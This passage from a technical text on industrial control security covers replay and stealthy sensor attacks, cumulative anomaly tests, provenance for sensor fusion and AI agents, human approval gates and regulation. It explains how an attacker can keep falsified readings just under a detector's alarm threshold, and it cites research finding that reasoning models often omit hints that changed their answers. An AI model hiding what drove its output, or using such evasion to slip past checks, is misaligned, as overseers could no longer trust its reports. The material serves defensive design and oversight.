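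Real sensor noise never repeats exactly, so a program that looks for identical stretches of data could detect a 21-second recording played in a loop. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) proposes a more general defence, which adds small random changes to the commands and checks that the sensor readings respond to them. The changes work like a nonce sent through the physical process, because an old recording can't contain the response to a new change. They also make control slightly less precise. The check has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control, which at Natanz would have meant outside the infected controller.

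### Does the value fit the prediction?

A plausibility check compares each reading with a prediction. For example, a simple physical model could predict the air pressure in a pneumatic gripper from the position of the supply valve. Let r be the gap between the measured and predicted values, divided by the standard deviation of that gap in normal operation. If the standard deviation is 0.02 bar, a gap of 0.04 bar gives r = 2.

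The obvious test raises an alarm whenever |r| exceeds a limit. With a limit of 3, ordinary noise causes a false alarm about once in 370 readings. Raising the limit to 4.4 reduces this to about once in 90,000, but a constant bias of 2 then takes around 120 readings to detect on average.

A cumulative test does better because it adds up small gaps:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b).

At each reading, the sum S changes by the gap |r| minus the allowance b, but it can't fall below zero. In this example, b is 1 and the alarm sounds when S reaches 10. With noise alone, |r| averages about 0.8, so S tends to shrink by 0.2 per reading and keeps returning to zero. Gaps of 0.4, 1.3, 0.7, 1.8 and 0.2 give S values of 0, 0.3, 0, 0.8 and 0. A constant bias of 2 raises the average |r| to about 2, so S grows by about 1 per reading and the alarm sounds after about ten readings. A limit of 4.4 on single readings has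 a similar rate of false alarms but takes twelve times as long to detect this bias.

The allowance also lets an attacker who controls the reported value avoid the alarm, because S never rises while |r| stays at or below 1. To keep |r| in that range, the attacker has to replace the noise in the real readings, which anyone who controls the device's software can do. If the attacker only added a constant bias of 1 to the real readings, the remaining noise would raise the average |r| to about 1.17, and S would reach 10 after roughly 60 readings.

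Different settings trade missed attacks against false alarms. For independent, normally distributed noise, the approximate figures are as follows.

| b | Alarm at S = | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a bias of 2 | Largest gap that never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1.5 |

Changing from b = 1 with an alarm at 10 to b = 1.5 with an alarm at 5 cuts false alarms to a tenth and detects a bias of 2 about as quickly, but it lets an attacker hide an error 50% larger. A site therefore has to decide how large a hidden error it can tolerate before it tunes the detector to reduce false alarms.

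At a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 readings, a sensor read every 10 ms gives a false alarm about every 17 minutes on average, as does a plant with 100 sensors that each report once a second. Real plants will usually do worse than the table, because successive errors tend to be similar and because the model is least accurate when the line starts up or changes product. If every alarm stops the conveyor, somebody will probably raise the alarm level or switch the test off.

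The cumulative test can miss a single false reading at an authorisation point. If S is at zero, one reading that is ten standard deviations off raises it only to 9, which does not trigger an alarm. One wrong reading does little harm in a large tank whose level changes slowly, but a release check may read the gripper pressure only once before it allows a restart, so one false reading is enough to allow it wrongly. The release check therefore also needs a limit on each individual reading.

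The harm a hidden bias can do depends on where the prediction comes from. If the prediction is the previous reading, an attacker can move the reported pressure by 0.02 bar at every step, and after 100 readings the report is 2 bar off while S is still zero. If the prediction comes from the valve position and a physical model instead, or from an independent sensor, the attacker can't move it by falsifying the gauge reading, and the hidden error stays near 0.02 bar.

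A designer can allow for this remaining error when setting the conditions for an action. A conservative rule described by Or authorises an action only if its constraints hold in every state consistent with the evidence. The warehouse robot from earlier needs 0.95 metres to stop. If its distance readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres and b = 1, the test can't rule out a constant false offset of 0.05 metres. A reading of 0.98 metres may then mean a true distance of 0.93 metres, so the robot should wait.

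Counting detected attacks is a poor way to evaluate these tests, because a capable attacker designs the attack to stay below the alarm threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), by Urbina and colleagues, proposes measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the process in a given time, and plotting this against the expected time between false alarms. A test that misses an attack can still be useful if it limits how far the attacker can push the process. In a 2011 simulation of a chemical reactor by Cárdenas and colleagues, attacks small enough to escape a cumulative test couldn't drive the reactor into an unsafe state. A process with narrower safety margins could give a different result.

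Rejecting a suspect reading after an alarm isn't automatically safe. Lotto and colleagues tested zero-trust enforcement, in which no device keeps its access merely because it had it before, by simulating falsified measurements in a standard 30-node model of a power grid. They warn that cutting off a suspicious sensor may also remove information that operators need, so their design can leave a reading visible to people while limiting its influence on automated control. In their simulations, revoking a device's authority to issue commands sometimes had physical consequences of its own, and they don't claim that the design consistently improves control. At the station, the equivalent would be to show the operator the pressure reading, marked as suspect, while the release check treats the pressure as unknown and refuses the restart.

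## Keeping the origin of evidence through fusion and machine perception

An operator can see that a reading is suspect only if the mark flagging it stays attached, but most software between a sensor and a decision combines readings instead of passing them on. A tracker turns a series of radar and camera measurements into a track, a running estimate of an object's position and speed. A mapping program merges thousands of laser distances into one map. A classifier, a program trained on examples to sort images into categories, reduces a picture to a label such as "gripper open". These results are easier to use than the raw readings, but they don't normally include a record of which readings produced them.

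An approver needs the names of the sources to judge how much weight to give their agreement. Two screens that show the same position seem to confirm each other, but one may be copying the other. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* that people who review a machine-made plan may not know which sources it used or how reliable they were, although the planning software had that information. They therefore extended an automated planner to include provenance in its plans.

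### Counting one radar twice

Suppose an automated forklift brings parts to the assembly station. A site rule lets it enter the loading area only if the standard deviation of its position along the aisle, roughly the typical size of the error, is below 1.5 m. The release check receives one estimate from the warehouse system and one from a traffic server, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. If the errors are independent, the best combination has a variance P (the square of the standard deviation) given by

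1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂.

With P₁ = P₂ = 4 m², this gives P = 2 m² and a standard deviation of 1.41 m, so the check lets the forklift in.

But both systems took the position from the same radar. Averaging a number with a copy of itself doesn't make it more accurate, so the true standard deviation is still 2 m and the position should have failed the check. If the errors are normally distributed, the position is more than 3 m off about 13% of the time, not the 3% that the fused figure implies. When each source alone gives 2 m, meeting a limit of 1.5 m requires at least two independent sources. But the rule doesn't mention independence, so the software doesn't check for it.

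The error grows if the two systems also exchange their results. Each time they fuse each other's latest estimate, the reported variance halves without any new measurement. After four exchanges, both report a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated a car and a truck that track a van approaching a junction and share their estimates. Fusing the estimates as if they were independent worked fairly well at first. As double counting of shared information built up, the calculated uncertainty of the car's estimate became so small that new measurements received too little weight, and the estimate overshot when the van turned. This was a single run, although Forsling and colleagues call the result typical.

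Estimates can share errors even when the trackers exchange no data. Their sensors may interfere with each other, or two trackers may both assume that a van will keep its speed, so that both are wrong in the same direction when it brakes. A list of the readings behind each estimate would not reveal this shared assumption, so the record should also name the motion model each tracker used.

### Covariance intersection and its price

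Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method in 1997 for combining estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. Covariance intersection replaces the formula above with

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The software usually chooses the ω that makes P smallest. It weights the two positions in the same way. For the forklift, 1/P is 1/4 whatever the value of ω, so the standard deviation stays at 2 m and the check refuses entry.

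Covariance intersection works because it counts shared information only once. The information in an estimate is 1/P. If the first estimate combines its own information a with shared information c, and the second combines b with the same c, adding the two gives a + b + 2c, which counts c twice. Covariance intersection gives ωa + (1 − ω)b + c, which counts c once but discounts each estimate's own information.

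Forsling and colleagues prove that the fused estimate's claimed error is never smaller than its true error, however the errors of the two original estimates are related, provided that neither original estimate understates its own error. The method therefore does not protect against a radar whose error is larger than it reports.

The table gives the standard deviation for the forklift in three cases. In the middle row, half of the information in each estimate comes from one shared radar reading.

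| What the estimates share | Treated as independent | Shared reading counted once | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.41 m | 1.41 m | 2 m |
| Half their information | 1.41 m | 1.63 m | 2 m |
| Everything | 1.41 m | 2 m | 2 m |

The top row shows the drawback of covariance intersection most clearly. Two independent radars would achieve 1.41 m, but the method reports 2 m, which keeps the forklift out. *State Estimation* (2026) calls such results pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as fully correlated and can't benefit from any independent information they contain. According to Forsling and colleagues, however, no smaller bound on the error is safe if nothing is known about the correlation.

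Covariance intersection loses less precision when the sources have different weaknesses. Suppose a radar measures distance to within 0.5 m but sideways position only to within 4 m, and a camera does the opposite. Covariance intersection gives about 0.7 m in both directions, compared with 0.5 m if the errors are known to be independent. This pair would satisfy the 1.5 m rule without proof that their errors are independent, so a site that wants a second source should choose one that is accurate where the first is not.

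The third column of the table requires the fusion program to identify which reading the two estimates share. Julier's lecture slides *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion* describe several ways to do this. Every node can broadcast its raw observations to all the others, which Julier says people do in practice, although it needs a great deal of bandwidth. A central node can subtract the estimate it sent out earlier from what comes back. If the network has only one path between any two nodes, each link can record what has already passed over it. In a network with loops, no method that uses only local information is both optimal and consistent.

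A station with a dozen sensors can probably label every estimate with the identifiers of the readings used to produce it. Vehicles that exchange tracks with each other, roadside equipment and cloud services soon can't keep a full record of those readings, so covariance intersection suits them better.

An auditor can also test whether an estimate is overconfident without knowing the origin of its data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends comparing actual errors with reported ones while the system runs. The auditor could park the forklift at surveyed marks on many separate occasions and divide each squared error by the reported variance. The ratios should average about 1. If the reported variance is 2 m² but the true variance is 4 m², they average 2. A persistent deviation from 1 shows that something is wrong, but the cause may be a timing error or a poor noise model instead of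 a shared source.

### A common format for origins

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is the usual data model for recording origins. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a program.

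PROV connects entities, activities and agents through named relations. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. One entity *was derived from* another. An entity *was attributed to* an agent, an activity *was associated with* an agent, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another. The relations are in the past tense because PROV records what happened. The record can also include a planned procedure, as a type of entity called a plan, so that someone can later check whether the work followed it.

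Suppose the assembly station has a camera that watches the gripper. The graph behind one restart could then look like this.

1. Camera 2 takes a picture. The activity is the exposure, which generates an entity, frame 48112. The camera is the agent.
2. The classification activity uses frame 48112, a particular model file and the camera's calibration file. It generates the label "gripper open, 0.97". The activity is associated with the perception program, which acts on behalf of the controls engineers.
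3. A copying activity uses the label and generates entry 907 in the context store.
4. The planning activity uses entry 907, the copy of the line mode and the production order. It generates the proposal to send RESUME. The planner is the agent and acts on behalf of the operator.
5. The confirmation activity uses the proposal and generates an approval. The operator is the agent.

An operator can check why the planner treats the gripper as open by following the graph back to the image. If an engineer discovers that someone knocked camera 2 out of position at 9:40, they can follow the graph forwards to every proposal that used a later frame.

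Each value in the context store needs its own identifier because PROV requires an entity to have fixed aspects. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may be two entities. Likewise, "the state of the gripper" is a series of entities. If the store overwrites the old value at each update, entry 907 will soon hold a different label, and the link from the proposal will lead to evidence that the planner never received.

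The difference between use and derivation is easier to miss. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. The station's recorder can establish that entry 907 was among the planner's inputs, but not that the proposal depended on it. PROV does not specify how to establish derivation. An engineer could change the label to "gripper closed" and rerun the planner several times, because a language model's answers vary, to see whether it still proposes the restart.

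A PROV graph also doesn't prove that an action was permitted. If it records that the planner acted on behalf of the operator, that is a claim by whoever wrote the record, and the release check still needs the delegation token to verify it. PROV's basic relations don't include standard deviations or confidence scores, so the site has to add them as its own attributes.

### Recording decisions about unmanned vehicles

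Researchers have tried PROV in IMPACT, a prototype command-and-control system in which one operator directs a team of simulated unmanned vehicles. The operator calls a "play", such as watching over another vehicle, and the software proposes vehicles and routes. By default it offers the solution it rates best, but the operator may choose another.

IMPACT's programs communicate through a central message hub. Without having to change the other programs' code, the researchers added a service that listens to all hub traffic and converts the relevant messages into a PROV graph while the system runs. For an ordinary play, the graph contains the play call as an activity that generates a mission. The mission derives from the set of solutions the software offered and is attributed to the operator and the chosen vehicle, so the record keeps both the decision and the operator's alternatives.

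The service also recorded actions initiated by machines. In one example, a policy checker predicts that a vehicle, Falcon-42, will enter a no-fly zone, and another program plans a new route. Depending on what the operator agreed to beforehand, the software either executes the new route at once or leaves it as a task for the operator. The graph records the policy checker, the violation it detected and the program that rerouted the vehicle on the operator's behalf.

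In a third example, the system sends vehicles to investigate a report of hostile forces, and the report proves false. Because the graph links the mission to the report, software can find the missions that no longer have a basis and prompt the operator to free the vehicles. Similarly, an approval at the assembly station could lapse if someone withdraws the label it was based on.

The work showed, on a very small scale, that a recorder can build such graphs from message traffic. It did not measure whether operators made better decisions with the graphs, so the expected gains in trust and accountability remain unproven. A recorder that listens on a hub also misses anything a program does internally or sends by another route.

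### What has to travel with a label

A label from a learned model needs more accompanying information than a switch reading, because the label's reliability depends on the model and the conditions in which the camera took the picture. A label that supports a physical action should carry at least the following.

| Item | What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprint of the model file, as well as its name | An update changes the error rate under the same name |
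| Input | Frame identifier, time, any cropping or resizing | The label describes an old picture or the wrong station |
| Camera calibration | Version and date of the file with lens and mounting data | Positions are wrong after someone moves the camera |
| Confidence | The score and the threshold for accepting a label | A score of 0.51 looks the same as 0.99 |
| Test of the confidence | Test pictures used and the result | A score of 0.97 means less than it appears to |

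"Calibration" has a second meaning in the last row. A model's confidence is calibrated if about 97% of the labels with a score of 0.97 are correct. If only 900 of 1,000 such labels are correct in a test, the error rate is 10%, more than three times the 3% that the score implies. The result applies only to pictures like those in the test, so it may no longer hold if a new lamp is installed above the station.

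Double counting affects labels too. Suppose two cameras watch the gripper and one classifier labels both pictures, mislabelling one picture in a hundred. If the errors were independent, both labels would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But if the classifier fails on a shiny gripper, both may be wrong almost once in a hundred. Ordinary covariance intersection doesn't help because it works with quantities that have a variance, such as positions. The cautious rule is to count two labels from the same model version as one source until tests show that they fail on different pictures.

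A planner built on a language model can also write out its reasons, for example "the gripper is open and the belt is clear". In PROV terms, this text is another entity that the planner generated. It belongs in the record, but it is not evidence of what caused the proposal. If the graph shows that the planner's inputs included no picture of the belt, the claim that the belt is clear had no sensor evidence to support it.

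A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, inserted hints to the answer into test questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but an approver can't tell from the text alone whether a stated reason is complete.

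### Provenance for AI agents

Several recent systems extend provenance records to programs built on such models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types to PROV for the AI agent, each tool it runs, each call to a model, the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. The paper applies this design to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible control settings and another program scores them. A language model then chooses among the settings, based partly on its earlier decisions.

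A wrong choice can therefore influence every later layer, and a print can have thousands. The graph lets a researcher trace a bad layer back to the prompt, scores and sensor data behind it. It is less helpful for tracing forward. Because each decision feeds into the next, a search for everything that layer 300 may have influenced returns the whole rest of the print. Narrowing this down would require a record of derivation, not just use. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development when the paper appeared. The first implementation recorded an agent's identifier and name but not the versions of its tools, although the model allows for them.

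Souza and colleagues capture this information by adding code to the agent's own tools and model calls, which gives access to prompts that an outside observer might not see. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that runs on the user's computer and whose provenance comes from observing what runs, not from the agent's own account. For a station, it seems best to combine the two approaches, with code inside the planner recording prompts and an independent recorder on the network logging the commands the planner sends. The two records can then be compared.

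*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) presents an architecture for AI agents that work with geographic data. The system must keep the versions, parameters, evidence identifiers and human decisions so that a completed cycle can be reconstructed without relying on hidden model reasoning. The paper tests the design by analysis and with an invented example, and leaves latency and cost to a later implementation.

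There is little evidence on overhead. Souza and colleagues reported near-zero overhead for an earlier version of their recording method in *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023), with up to 100,000 tasks on a supercomputer. That result is weak evidence for a small computer beside a conveyor, where recording competes with the classifier for processing time. Storage is easier to estimate. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second and needs one kilobyte of provenance for each label produces about 2.6 gigabytes of records a day. At one megabyte each, the pictures would take 2.6 terabytes. A site could keep a record for every label and store pictures only when a proposal relied on them, but it would have to decide within seconds, before the camera's buffer overwrites them.

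## Choosing which actions need approval, and whose

Even when its evidence is well documented, a site has to decide which actions need approval, and whose, before it places any approval gates. If the operator had to confirm all 1,000 starts the conveyor makes in a month, most confirmations would be for a belt with nobody near it. If a rule released every start automatically, nobody would have to look at the belt after a technician had cleared a jam.

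Papantoniou and Hilton make it a design principle of their geographic software that a person decides when the risk, the consequences, the uncertainty or the state of the evidence calls for it, and that low-risk operations go ahead within approved limits. A plant needs more specific criteria. The five main ones are severity, reversibility, uncertainty of the evidence, how routine the action is, and how long the system can safely wait.

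### Sorting actions into three groups

An analyst can sort actions into those that a policy allows outright, those that it allows under conditions, and those that need a person's approval.

1. Describe the action together with its circumstances. "Restart the conveyor" is too broad, because a restart after a wait for parts differs from a restart after a jam.
2. Estimate the worst credible result if the action is wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it in time. If the worst result is scrap or lost production, a policy can allow the action outright.
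3. For the remaining actions, look for conditions that remove the danger and that a machine can check.
4. Check whether the action stays safe in every state the evidence allows. If it does, and the action is routine, a policy can allow it under those conditions.
5. Give everything else to a person, provided that the system can wait for the answer.
6. If it can't wait, change the action, have a person approve a plan beforehand, or forbid it.

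At the assembly station, this could give the following result.

| Action and circumstances | Worst credible result | Group | Condition or approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the conveyor | Lost production | Policy | None |
| Restart after a wait for parts, area empty | Injury, if the area sensor missed someone | Policy under conditions | RUN mode, gripper open, safety-rated area sensor clear, fresh readings |
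| Restart after someone cleared a jam | Crushed hand | Person | Operator who can see the whole belt |
| Switch off the area sensor for maintenance | Injury in a later restart | Person | Safety technician |
| Change the restart conditions | Many wrong restarts | Person | Two controls engineers |

Even if a command can be reversed, the action counts as reversible only if somebody would notice the mistake and undo its effect before it did harm.

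When evidence is uncertain, the system should ask a person only if that person can find out more than the system can. If two pressure gauges on a gripper disagree, asking helps if the operator can walk to the gripper and look at it. An operator at a remote console has only the two readings the release check uses and can only guess, so the system should refuse the release.

Sites are most likely to misuse the criterion of routine. Suppose an engineer wants a policy to release restarts after jams because operators have approved 300 in a row without an accident. If each restart carries the same independent risk, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 100. At 30 restarts a month, that still allows an accident about every three months. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless restarts, or 83 years. Operators also checked all 300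 restarts, so the record is little evidence about restarts that nobody checks. The engineer needs a physical reason to expect those to be safe, such as a guard that keeps hands off the belt whenever the motor has power.

Scoring each criterion from 1 to 5 and averaging the scores can hide the most dangerous actions. An action that could kill someone scores 5 for severity and 5 for reversibility, but if the evidence is good, the action is routine and waiting is harmless, it scores 1 on the other three criteria and averages 2.6. An action that scores 3 on every criterion would be treated more strictly. The procedure therefore considers severity and reversibility first and uses the other criteria only to decide how to control the danger.

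The approver should be someone who can see the danger, has authority over it and did not propose the action. The EU Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2026) contains a version of the first requirement. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and leave them time to get out or to prevent the start. If two people must approve, their accounts should belong to separate trust domains.

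### The time test

A person can approve an action only if there is time to ask. The simplest case is a system that can hold still safely while it waits, as the stopped conveyor usually can. If the system can't, approval fits only when

T_harm > T_link + T_person + T_stop.

T_harm is the time until harm occurs if nobody intervenes. T_link is the round-trip transmission time, and T_person is the time the person needs to notice the request, understand it and answer. T_stop is the time needed to reach a safe state if the answer is no.

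A tank that will overflow in 20 minutes leaves plenty of time for human approval. Even if transmission takes two seconds, the operator five minutes and the valve half a minute, the total is under six minutes. The designer should use slow values for each of these times, not averages. An operator who usually answers in 4 seconds but takes 30 seconds one time in twenty has an average of about 5 seconds, and a design that allows only that long fails one time in twenty.

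The warehouse robot described by Or cannot ask for approval while moving at 1.2 metres per second and still be able to obey a refusal. It needs 0.95 metres to stop from that speed, and it would travel 4.8 metres while waiting for an answer that takes 4 seconds. It would therefore need 5.75 metres of clear aisle when it asked. It has only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, which it would cover in two thirds of a second.

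Slowing the robot to give a person time to respond doesn't help much, because with 0.8 metres of clearance it could move at only about 0.14 metres per second during a 4-second wait. If an on-board rule made the decision instead, the robot could move at 1 metre per second, since it would need only 0.76 metres to stop. Or's gate can authorise, modify, block or escalate an action, or fall back to another one. Here, modifying the speed from 1.2 to 1 metre per second would let the robot stop within its clearance without waiting for a person.

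The robot could also stop and then ask. That suits rare obstacles but not everyday movement. If it asked at 200 crossings a day and each answer took 10 seconds, it would stand still for 33 minutes a day.

Human approval therefore has to cover a plan or a zone beforehand. A supervisor might allow the robot to use aisles 3 to 5 until 14:00, at no more than 1.2 metres per second, as long as its sensors show enough clear distance to stop. The supervisor judges whether those aisles suit a robot at that time of day, and the robot's on-board software applies the distance rule many times a second. The approval should also state what ends it early, such as someone opening the aisle gate. The drawback is that the supervisor has to anticipate situations, whereas a person approving a single movement can look at the actual one.

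### Why a stop should not wait

A stop should not need approval, because a needless stop loses some production, while a stop that waits 4 seconds for confirmation lets the warehouse robot travel another 4.8 metres. The case for approval is stronger for starting, since a delayed start loses production but a wrong one can injure someone.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, contains the same asymmetry. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after someone has given a stop command. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. Starting the machine, or restarting it after any stoppage, normally requires a person to operate a control provided for that purpose. In automatic mode, the machine may restart without intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A planner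 that restarts the belt by itself would probably have to rely on that exception.

At the station, the operator, the interlock and the planner should each be able to stop the belt alone, while a restart requires every condition to hold at once. The drawback is false stops. If ten devices can each stop the line and each does so wrongly once a month, the line loses ten runs a month and somebody will want to bypass the devices. Attackers can also cause stops, as the two emergency shutdowns at the refinery showed. The remedy is to record what caused each stop and repair the source, not to add a confirmation step.

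Some systems are not safe when they stop. An aircraft can't stop in flight, a car that halts in the fast lane endangers the traffic behind it, and a chemical reactor may overheat if its cooling pump stops. Designers have to choose another safe state for each of these, such as landing at the nearest suitable site, pulling over or continuing to cool. The system then moves to that state instead of stopping, without waiting for approval, so people should take particular care when they approve the choice of state beforehand.

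### Levels of automation as a design tool

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) presents the best-known scheme for dividing work between people and machines. It distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the decision stage, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). The last column of the table shows the scale applied to a restart.

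| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No restart |
| 2–4 | Suggests all options, a few, or one | No restart |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | No restart |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | Restart |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Restart |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked or if it chooses to | Restart |
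| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | Restart |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a gate, because at level 6 an absent operator has the same effect as one who agrees. A veto window is also useless if it closes before the operator could have read the proposal and replied.

To use the scheme, a designer chooses a provisional level for each stage and considers its effect on the operator's workload, skills, awareness of the situation and reliance on the machine. The designer then adjusts the levels according to how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. Parasuraman and colleagues favour a high degree of automation for acquiring and analysing information if the automation is reliable. They favour it for decisions only if the risk is low. At the station, software could gather and analyse all the readings. It could decide on routine restarts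 at level 7 and on restarts after a jam at level 5.

Some critics object to the idea of levels. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a US Defense Science Board task force, advised the Pentagon to abandon them, partly because they focus attention on the machine instead of on how people and machines work together. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, argues that automating a task changes the person's work instead of simply removing part of it. For example, an operator who used to start the belt and now approves restarts has a different job, which can go wrong in different ways.

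The experimental evidence is mixed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance, but people coped worse when it failed, especially once it had moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), did not find this trade-off among professional operators in nuclear control-room simulators. The scale is therefore more useful as a checklist for one decision than for predicting how a whole plant's crew will perform.

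### What civil rules demand

Except for weapons, which have their own rules, the law mostly requires that a person be able to intervene, and seldom that a person approve each action.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough. The article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately verify a match. This requirement has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

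None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in electricity and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product law. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

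The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it solely for automation or better performance. The station's planner restarts the belt to keep production moving, so it could fall outside the high-risk category even though a wrong restart can injure someone.

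The Machinery Regulation is more concrete. Machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, which makes a zone like the robot's aisles a design requirement. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a remote supervisor, the supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. Even with a supervisor, the machine's own control system must perform the safety functions.

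Road vehicle regulation shows how a rule can deal with a person who doesn't answer. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. Its current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the systems' maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, asking the driver to take over. According to UNECE, on-board screens that the driver is using for other activities must switch off as soon as the demand begins.

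The car keeps driving itself while it waits for the driver to respond to a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, though it can begin immediately after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, so a transition demand works only if the system can handle that distance without the driver. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or steers without the driver's approval.

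Driverless vehicles may have nobody available to approve their actions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, trucks and some small four-wheeled vehicles, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and must monitor the vehicles in service. The main human approval thus takes place before any vehicle drives itself. Countries have at least six months to object to a new UN regulation of this kind, so this one can't take effect before late December 2026.

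In the United States, small drones generally fly under Part 107 rules, which require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed separate rules in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Operators would obtain approval for an area, giving its boundaries and the approximate number of flights a day. A flight coordinator would oversee largely automated flights, and the operator would need procedures for a lost connection. The proposal combines zone approval with a person on the loop. The final rules may differ.

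The guidance on industrial control that the nine cybersecurity agencies issued in 2025 is advisory. It recommends keeping a person in the loop for consequential decisions and building in ways to fail safely without the AI. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants. Under this guidance, a language model at the station could propose restarting the belt but shouldn't decide whether it is safe to do so.

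### The case for more approvals and the case for fewer

The best argument for more human approvals is that a rule covers only what its writers foresaw. An operator may smell burning or notice a colleague's sleeve caught in the belt guard, and the release check covers neither. The operator's confirmation may also be the only input that a compromised program can't supply. The case for human approvals is stronger with learned planners, because nobody has a complete list of the ways they fail.

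One reason to require fewer approvals is that people tend to check less carefully when nearly every proposal is fine. Delays also reduce production, and technicians who wait too long for a confirmation may start the motor at the drive's keypad instead. A confirmation button can also create what Niazi and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", in which the blame falls on an operator who had no real control.

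Requiring approval for fewer actions can be safer if those actions include most of the dangerous ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two of a station's 1,000 restarts in a month are dangerous, and both follow jams. An operator who confirms only the 30 restarts after jams, and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, lets through an average of 0.2 a month. An operator who confirms all 1,000, and has become careless enough to catch only half, lets through one. But if the dangerous restarts can occur anywhere among the 1,000, the first operator rarely sees them and lets through about 1.9 a month, while the second still lets through one.

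Fewer approvals are therefore better only if the site's staff know in advance which actions are dangerous. At a new station, they can learn this by having operators confirm every restart at first, while the operators are still alert, and recording which restarts they refuse. If nearly all refusals follow jams, the sorting is probably right. If operators also refuse restarts after ordinary waits for parts, the release conditions are missing something, and a person should keep approving those restarts until engineers find out what.

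## Checking the approval again before the action takes effect

An operator who confirms a restart judges the line as it is at that moment. The belt starts only after the command has crossed the network and the PLC has reached its next scan, and a colleague may press pause in between. Approval by policy has the same weakness, because a rule tests the readings that exist when it runs. Even with well-chosen approvers, some component has to check, just before the belt moves, that the approval still applies.

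### What a gate receives and returns

Or describes the gate as a function with four inputs and five possible outcomes. The inputs are the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the constraints in force, and evidence of how reliable the estimate is, such as sensor health.

- **Allow:** the command continues unchanged.
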